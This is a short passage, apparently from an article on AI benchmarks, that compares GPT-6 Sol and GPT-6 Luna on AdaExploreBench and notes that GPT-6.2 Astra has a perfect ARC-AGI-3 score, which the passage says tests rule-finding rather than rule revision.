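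The missing models could do much better. GPT-6 Sol scored 27 points higher than GPT-6 Luna on AdaExploreBench, and GPT-6.2 Astra has a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, though ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can find rules, not whether it can revise them.
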